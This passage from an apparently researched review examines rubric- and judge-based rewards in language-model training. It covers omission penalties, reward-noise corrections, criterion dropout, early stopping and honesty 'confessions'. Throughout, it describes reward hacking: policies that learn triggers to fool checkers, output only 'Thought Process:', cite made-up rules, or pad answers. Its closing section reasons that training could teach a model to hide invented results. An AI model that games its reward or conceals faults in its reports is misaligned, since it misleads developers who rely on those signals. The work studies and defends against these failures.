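*ClaimDiff-RL* also tests a reward that prices errors one by one. The judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and decides which side is wrong and how serious the error is. In the simpler of two versions,

reward = 1 − (total weight of the policy's errors) / (largest possible weight × number of differences)

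False claims and missing facts both count as errors. The other version also subtracts the reference caption's errors from those in the policy's caption. This pushes the policy towards fuller captions, because a correct detail that the reference lacks can count as a missing fact in the reference.

The researchers trained this second version with three sets of weights for mild, moderate and severe errors, then counted the errors per caption on 160 images that people had described.

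| Weights (mild, moderate, severe) | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A simple calculation suggests why. Assume that the judge treats an omission as a mild error, with weight 1, and a false claim as a severe one, with weight w. The reference mentions a detail, and the policy would describe it correctly with probability p. Leaving it out costs 1. Stating it costs (1 − p)·w on average. If the number of differences stays fixed, stating the detail pays when

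p > 1 − 1/w

If false claims and missing facts have equal weight, the policy should guess at every detail, however unsure it is. If a false claim weighs 1.6 times as much as a missing fact, the policy should include a detail only when it is at least 37.5% sure, and at twice the weight, only when it is at least 50% sure. The judge's actual severity ratings are messier than this, but the results move in the predicted direction. The heaviest weights led to 0.86 fewer false claims and 0.43 more missing facts per caption, which is an improvement overall.

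This is better evidence of causation than the correlations from the medical runs, because the researchers changed the weights and kept the rest of the reward the same. It shows that how much a policy leaves out depends on how heavily the reward penalizes omissions relative to other errors. It doesn't show that lighter penalties for omissions produce clearer captions, since the researchers counted errors and didn't test whether readers came away with an accurate understanding. Gemini also wrote the training references and judged both the training outputs and the final test. Three people who checked about 300 of its labels agreed with 87% of them.

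### When listing is useful

Whether a long list is a fault depends partly on who reads it. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested CapRL-3B, a captioning model whose developers had rewarded captions that let a language model answer questions about a picture from the text alone. This reward penalizes omissions, because a caption loses credit whenever it lacks an answer. The policy writes each caption without access to the questions, so it scores best by covering everything.

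| Model | Average length | Usefulness for answering questions | Correctness and completeness | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 131 | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| CapRL-3B | 403 | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 |
| Ye and colleagues' model | 175 | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 |

CapRL-3B's captions were three times as long as the original model's and much better for answering questions. They did worse only when a judge compared whole captions and chose between them. CapRL-3B is the better choice for a program that searches captions for facts, but it may not be for a person who wants to know what is in a picture.

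Ye and colleagues built their own reward from three scores. The first is the share of the caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second is the share of the reference caption's claims that the new caption covers, which again penalises omissions. The third is a rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, which drops to zero if the caption is much longer or shorter than the reference. They standardise each score within the group before adding the scores up, because a plain sum can give the same total to an accurate caption with gaps and a full one with errors.

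With this reward, captions grew by about a third and improved on all three measures. The reward still penalized omissions, so an omission penalty doesn't lead to endless listing when false claims and clumsy writing are also penalized. The comparison doesn't show which factor kept the captions short, and CapRL-3B came from a different team with different training data.

Developers train note-taking programs with the same worry in mind. In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide what a chatbot should save from its conversations. Most of the reward depended on how well another model could answer questions from the saved notes. With that reward alone, the model would do best by saving everything, which raises costs and makes the right note harder to find.

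Fei and colleagues therefore added two checks. The first is a set of trap questions about things that don't belong in memory, such as a chatbot's stock encouragement, and the correct answer is that no such note exists. Shortening an unwanted note doesn't help, because a trap question still exposes it. The second is a penalty for notes that grow too fast compared with the conversation.

Both safeguards against hoarding are small. There were 8,599 traps and 164,576 ordinary questions about single stretches of conversation, and at most 15% of the stretches had a trap. The largest possible growth penalty is 0.3, while the rewards can add up to 3. The finished model did well on several memory tests. The design shows that Fei and colleagues expected a reward for recall to encourage hoarding, but they didn't train a version without the traps or the growth penalty, so we don't know how much hoarding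 there would have been.

### Asking for everything

A longer answer does not always have better coverage. Santillana asked five models to state every fact that the racing data supported, instead of just asking them to explain the decision. Average coverage of the relevant facts fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

That result looks striking but depends heavily on one model.

| Model | Coverage, ordinary request | Coverage, asked for every fact |
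|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Without Grok, the average barely changes, from 0.55 to 0.52. Santillana concludes that the extra words didn't add the important facts, but he doesn't report how long the answers were under the second request. The share of supported claims held steady or rose for every model, which would also fit shorter, more cautious answers. He also warns that technical failures in scoring lowered coverage and reversed a ranking in his own tests before he corrected them. A fall from 0.84 to 0.27 on a request for more facts is odd enough that I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

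In the same study, the small model Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on example explanations, covered 97% of the relevant facts in English with 5.6 claims per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without fine-tuning, covered 73% with 8.2 claims. The small model had a large advantage because its examples came from templates that state the facts being tested. Still, the result shows that a model can cover nearly all the relevant facts with few claims if it has learned which facts count. A policy trained against a hidden rubric doesn't have this information, so it adds more claims instead.

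### Omissions that matter

Omissions can still be harmful. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, studied what happens when an assistant has a reason to be brief. The study used 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical items that the user needs to know and a few optional ones that an answer can safely omit. Five models answered every question twice, once with the line "Prefers short, simple answers" added to their memory of the user and once without it.

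The share of answers that lacked a critical item was 4 to 16% without that line and 12 to 64% with it. In 78 to 96% of the incomplete answers, the assistant did not tell the user that it had left something out.

In one case, the assistant knows that the user has a petrol generator and an attached garage, and the user asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite normally answered in 333 words, opening with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in the garage. With the preference for brevity, it answered in 23 words, telling the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house and garage but no longer mentioning carbon monoxide.

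Length explains most of the effect. Across the models, answers written with this or a similar cue in memory missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without one, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length. A length penalty in training could therefore cause similar omissions, although Cahyono tested prompts and didn't train any models.

He also tested ways to restore the critical items. In a harder version of the test, where the memory described an anxious user and the question asked for a simple answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro missed critical items in 47% of answers. The rate fell to 31% with an instruction never to leave out anything important, and to 19% when the model first listed one to three points the user must know, without looking at the user's preferences, and then wrote the answer around them. Listing these points first separates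 critical items from optional ones, a distinction that a rubric loses when it rewards every detail.

It isn't clear how often such gaps hurt anyone. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans was 20 to 23% in every condition, probably because the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. No human readers took part, and no subject experts checked the critical items.

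### How far the claim holds

The claim that penalising omissions teaches models to list details is well supported for one kind of reward, a rubric made up almost entirely of presence criteria. Answers got longer in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, and the criteria that were easiest to satisfy gained most. The caption results add some evidence of cause, since a policy left out more when the relative penalty for omissions fell. This evidence doesn't include a direct test on written answers in which only the omission penalty changed.

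Moderate evidence suggests that such training makes answers worse overall. Three strong judges all rated the answers worse, but their instructions favoured short answers, and some of the decline came from the training judge's mistakes. The effect ranged from severe in medicine with a weak judge to slight in science with a strong one.

The second half of the claim, that models list details *instead of* conveying the main point, is still a guess, because no experiment here tested what readers took the answer to be. The guess is reasonable, since a conclusion is harder to find in an answer nearly three times as long, but a longer answer may also be more likely to contain the main point.

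The claim is wrong as a general rule. Ye and colleagues penalised omissions and got captions that were only somewhat longer and scored better on every measure they used. Removing the pressure to be complete creates its own problem, as the shrinking captions show. Listing becomes the best strategy when a reward rises with each mention and falls little for false claims, padding or poor organisation.

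## Which remedies work against which error

A remedy has to match the error. Some errors come from the rubric, such as rewarding listing, and others come from the judge, such as crediting half-met criteria, so improving only one leaves the other's errors in place. The evidence is also stronger for some remedies than for others. Researchers have tried some in full training runs and others only on fixed sets of answers, which can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the remaining faults.

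### Correcting the reward for random errors

If a judge's errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues derived two ways of doing this and tested both in training. The backward correction replaces the training reward r̃ with

corrected reward = (r̃ − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

For the judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.29, for an accepted answer and about −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers get the higher reward 80% of the time and wrong answers get it 10% of the time, so their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0, the same as a faultless judge would give.

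This remedy adds noise. The reward gap between an accepted and a rejected answer is 1/J, which is 1.43 here but 5 for a judge with J = 0.2, so each wrong verdict moves the policy further.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It multiplies the push on an accepted answer by ρ− and the push on a rejected one by ρ− − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 for the same judge. The average push is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 on wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

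Ordinary GRPO cancels both corrections. Each correction multiplies the verdict by one constant and adds another, and GRPO removes such changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with three accepted, the advantages are +1.29 for accepted answers and −0.77 for rejected ones, with or without the corrections. Cai and colleagues therefore left out this step and scaled the rewards by a fixed or slowly changing number.

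In their test with a real rule-based checker, they sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small grading model. The share TinyV overturned gave a running estimate of the false-negative rate. This estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable for a rule-based checker in mathematics. The table gives average scores on six maths tests with one attempt per problem.

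| Model | Checker alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. With eight attempts per problem, it helped two of the models and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

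It's unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting errors. When errors are random, the uncorrected reward already moves the model in the right direction on average. The forward correction only adds a constant to every reward, which, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't change the average update. Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in the learning rate. The table has no run that drops GRPO's standardisation but keeps the uncorrected reward, so some of the improvement may come from the new scaling.

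Two other results also suggest that the forward correction may have helped by stabilising training rather than by offsetting errors in the reward. In a test with artificial errors, it worked about equally well when it assumed false-negative rates between 0.1 and 0.3, although the true rate was 0.2. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on artificially noisy rewards without a correction, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Slower learning of maths wouldn't cause that drop, so the uncorrected run was probably unstable, and a change that only stabilised it would have looked like a successful correction.

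Neither method removes a systematic error. Suppose the judge adds an average of 0.2 to the scores of answers that restate the question. The backward correction divides this by 0.7 along with everything else, so restating the question now earns 0.29 and being correct earns 1, the same ratio as before.

Cai and colleagues derive the same limit and recommend a more robust checker where verdicts depend on style. They also tested errors whose rate depended on the answer's format, and the corrected runs averaged 31 to 32 points, against 17.6 without a correction. But only the false-negative rate varied, from 5% for some formats to 45% for others. Wrong answers had a 20% chance of credit in every format, so the policy could not raise that chance by changing format.

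### Mixing in a perfect checker

Countering exploitable false positives requires a source of reward that doesn't make the same errors. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between their faulty checkers and a perfect one during training.

When the fault would have caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough. True accuracy rose late but came close to that of clean training. In a 500-step run with 256 answers per step, this schedule requires 12,800 perfectly checked answers. When the fault would have caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed it, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

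In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger anyway, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once every answer contained the trigger, the policy learned only from the training steps that used the perfect checker, which explains why the result looks like a delay.

This also suggests why a collapse is harder to prevent. A perfect checker provides a useful training signal only if some answers are correct. At the 0.6% accuracy of Qwen's collapsed "python" run, only about one in forty groups of four answers would contain a correct one. Training has to use the perfect checker often enough to keep accuracy from falling that far.

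Open-ended tasks have no perfect checker, so a developer would have to substitute a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a strong judge that cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Using such a judge on every tenth step would make grading 2.9 times as expensive, and using it on every second step would make it 10.5 times as expensive. The stronger judge would also make errors, and the policy could still learn to exploit those that both judges share. None of these studies tested alternation with an imperfect substitute.

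### Teaching the judge about its mistakes

A developer can also collect answers that fooled the judge and train it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues did this after the collapse in which their policy wrote only "Thought Process:". They trained a grader with additional examples that contained only such an opening, labelled as wrong, and the new grader rejected nearly all answers of that type. This result on fixed sets of answers shows that a judge can learn to reject a known trick, but a policy in training may find new ones.

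The evidence from training is less encouraging. Huang and colleagues made a grader more accurate, but a policy still hacked it. Made-up platform rules still fooled Liu's judge after several rewrites of its instructions. In both cases, the developers had improved the judge on the answers they knew about.

Changing how a judge works may help for longer than guarding against a list of known tricks. On fixed sets of maths answers, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had to solve the problem before seeing the candidate answer. Stronger judges and some reasoning judges also reduced exploitation in training. But such judges can still have blind spots, and because the policy changes during training, a developer who hardens a judge only once beforehand will not have tested it on the later policy's answers. Repeating the search for failures on answers from the latest checkpoint would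 make more sense.

### Scoring each answer on part of the rubric

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that earns credit on one criterion earns it at every step. Yang and colleagues changed this with Rubric Dropout. At each step, a random share of the criteria for a prompt doesn't count towards the reward:

reward = total weight of the met criteria that remain / total weight of the criteria that remain

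All sixteen answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset of criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by drawing easier ones. Each subset has at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

Dropping criteria at random hardly changes the average push, since every criterion is equally likely to count, but it does change how reliable the push is. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. One answer leads its rivals on a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads on six criteria with weight 1 each. Both have an average lead of 3, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 6, while the second's falls between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. The model should therefore be slower to learn a trick that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this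 as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy on prompts it had not trained on. These were the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and 368 research questions from ResearchQA for science. The science training data is also built from ResearchQA, so the science test is less independent of the training than the medical one.

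In the runs without dropout, the two judges' scores again diverged. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the strong judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the strong judge fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the average score from the strong judge between steps 400 and 600.

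| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these runs, and the largest science model gained most, especially on demanding criteria. At step 600, dropping half the criteria raised the strong judge's acceptance rate from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria that require a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for criteria that require an example. In an extra test on the medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of a good answer.

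The medical gains are less convincing than they look in the table. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues repeated only the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table did not replicate. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the large science model are well above this difference between runs.

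Even there, dropout only slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The peak score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better policy than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when the policy has peaked.

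### Near-duplicate criteria

Dropping one criterion has little effect if another requires almost the same thing. One medical rubric in the study covers nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. One criterion requires the peak age range of 2 to 3 years, and another requires the same range in a separate sentence. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only one time in eight.

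Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block. Compared with dropping criteria separately, this raised the strong judge's average score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size.

The largest of these gains, again for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, dropping criteria separately did better than block dropout, 26.2 against 25.1. Block dropout also did better in the other five combinations, so it probably helps, but by an uncertain amount.

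Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which is meant to concentrate training on the most informative criteria by giving more weight to those on which the answers in a group differ. The policy scored 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and GPT-4o-mini gave it more undeserved credit, possibly because the criteria on which answers differ include those the policy has learned to game in only some of its answers. The difference is small, however, and Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of POW3R without smoothing over time or balancing between types of criteria.

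### Why dropping criteria doesn't stop listing

The strong judge in these experiments also graded with a rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, both judges will reward it, and the gap between them will not show the error. The results are therefore evidence about undeserved credit, but they don't show that dropout corrects specification errors.

Criterion dropout probably wouldn't stop a judge from favoring answers that list every detail. In the rubric with one conclusion and nine details, the clear answer meets three of the ten criteria and the full list meets all ten. If five criteria remain after dropout, the clear answer meets at most three and the list meets all five, so the list wins whichever criteria are dropped. Dropout makes it harder to gain from a single criterion, but it does least to reduce an advantage spread across many criteria, like the list's.

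### Changing what the rubric asks for

Specification errors call for a change to the rubric, most directly by adding absence criteria, which check that an answer doesn't contain a given fault. In work that both Mahmoud's and Yang's teams cite, He and colleagues saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader, so they added a fixed set of criteria against known tricks. Such criteria take effort to write and can cover only faults that someone has already noticed. They also need enough weight. A criterion against padding, for example, must outweigh the credit a padded answer earns for material that a clear answer leaves out.

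Some developers revise the rubric while the policy trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of answers during training, because a rubric written beforehand can miss behaviors that the policy develops later. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to models that write research reports.

Revising the rubric in this way could help against listing. A model that compares a padded answer with a clear one might detect the padding even if the original rubric never mentions it, and could then add a criterion against it. But judges tend to miss omissions without instructions on what to look for, so a revised rubric could come to penalise mainly visible faults and let the policy leave things out. If the model that writes the criteria misses the same errors as the grader, revision will not correct them.

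*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward errors do the most damage near the top of the scale, where training pushes the policy. A rubric may separate bad answers from decent ones but still give full marks to both good and excellent ones. With such a rubric, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is good.

The remedy is to compare strong answers and write criteria that separate excellent ones from good ones. For the bicarbonate question, "mentions overcorrection" might become "explains how the risk of overcorrection limits the first dose". This could backfire if the new criteria are just more items to include. Adding a tenth detail to the rubric with nine would separate the answers further, but it would also strengthen the push towards listing. The new criteria would have to reward choosing and explaining the right details, which is harder for a judge to check.

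Mahmoud and colleagues showed the reversal between judging with and without a rubric. They name reweighting, targeted negative criteria and rubrics updated during training as next steps, but they tested none of them, so it is still unknown whether these remedies work against the reversal.

A length limit is much easier to add, but in the science runs it only capped the padding and gave the policy no incentive to write less than the maximum. Late in training without dropout, every answer from Yang and colleagues' largest science policy ran until it hit the limit, and many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A lower limit or a penalty per word would encourage shorter answers, but could also lead the policy to omit warnings that users need, as brief answers did in Cahyono's tests.

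### Knowing when to stop

When a policy improves first and deteriorates later, stopping training at the right time can help more than any change to the reward. The obvious way to find that time is to compare the training judge with a stronger one. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the stronger judge can't produce a false alarm, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without making it fall. They add that this doesn't hold for a judge whose errors change as the policy does. Such errors can also hide a problem, as they did when Liu's policies learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

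Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it compares how the policy answers with and without the rubric in view. The steps are:

1. Show the policy the rubric along with the prompt, and sample ten answers. Do this for 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it when it can see the rubric. (A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so it is closer to zero for likely text.)
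3. Calculate the same average for the same answer when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and take the mean over all the answers.

The result is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric are less likely without it. Suppose an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. As the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it, the gap shrinks towards zero.

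In each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 during training. Correlations this high are common between two curves that both rise and then flatten, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. With the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, and then stalled or widened again. The training reward peaked at or just before the end of the run. Watching the gap would therefore have given a developer a reason to stop that the training reward didn't provide. The pattern also appeared in the larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

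Mahmoud and colleagues found these peaks after the runs had finished, and they didn't use the gap to stop a run automatically. A developer in the middle of a run would have to decide whether a dip is the turning point or noise, and an error of 100 steps matters when the policy peaks at around step 200.

The gap also can't detect a bad rubric. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad will appear to improve. This happened under the strong judge in medicine, where the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric. Catching this kind of failure requires comparing answers without the rubric.

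### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches the records of a training run for reward hacking. The agent receives the step number, prompt, answer and score of each sample. It can inspect the samples, run calculations on them, and estimate the step where hacking began, with evidence. It doesn't receive the separate scores that reveal hacking in CHERRL, so it works with information that a developer would normally have.

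CHERRL makes it possible to test such an agent because the researchers know which preference they planted and can calculate when the policy began to exploit it. That calculation isn't always precise. The twelve pairs of thresholds put the start between steps 68 and 79 for the warm closing on HealthBench, but between steps 301 and 443 for the three-part layout on VerInstruct. In the second case, an agent that answered "step 400" could be exactly right or 99 steps late, depending on the thresholds.

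The planted preferences are also easier to recognise than many real faults. Someone who reads a few hundred answers can see that more and more of them contain self-praise. It is harder to spot a policy that slowly adds true but unhelpful details, and its answers may look better to the agent too. The agent is most likely to help with habits that are visible in the text but nobody thought to measure, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

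### Paying for honest reports

OpenAI has tried training a model to admit when it has exploited errors in its reward, without correcting the errors themselves. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), the model answers as usual, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards this report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that its reports became modestly more honest.

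The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn credit. The argument is that honesty can remain the best strategy even when the judge of the reports makes mistakes, as long as an honest report has a higher chance of earning credit (a) than a false one (d). This condition, a > d, is the same as J > 0. It holds, for example, if the judge verifies 60% of honest reports and is fooled by half of the false ones (a = 0.6, d = 0.5).

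The argument holds for random errors but can fail for systematic ones, because the policy can learn to write the kind of false report that earns credit most often. Suppose plain denials earn credit 30% of the time and detailed, confident denials 70% of the time. If the two are equally common at first, denials earn credit 50% of the time on average, and honest reports seem the better choice at 60%. But confident denials earn credit more often than honest reports, so training will favour them once the policy writes them often enough. If training also made denials more convincing, as it did with wrong answers in Zhou's experiment, 60% might no longer be enough. A developer would have to track d throughout training and compare a with the success rate of the most successful type of denial.

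Honest reports are likely to have an advantage over false ones because judges are much better at checking a specific statement than at detecting that something is missing. A report that discloses a skipped test or an invented source gives the judge a specific statement to check, while one that falsely claims everything went well leaves the judge to find the fault without help.

The hardest cases are faults the judge can't detect even when it checks for them. If the model invented a result and no record shows this, a denial will nearly always earn credit, while an admission may earn less because the judge can't confirm it either. For such faults d can exceed a, and training would then teach the model to hide what the developer most needs to know. Honesty about visible faults might carry over to hidden ones, since habits spread beyond the prompts where a judge rewarded them. But admitting only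 what a judge could discover would earn as much reward as full honesty on visible faults and more on hidden ones.
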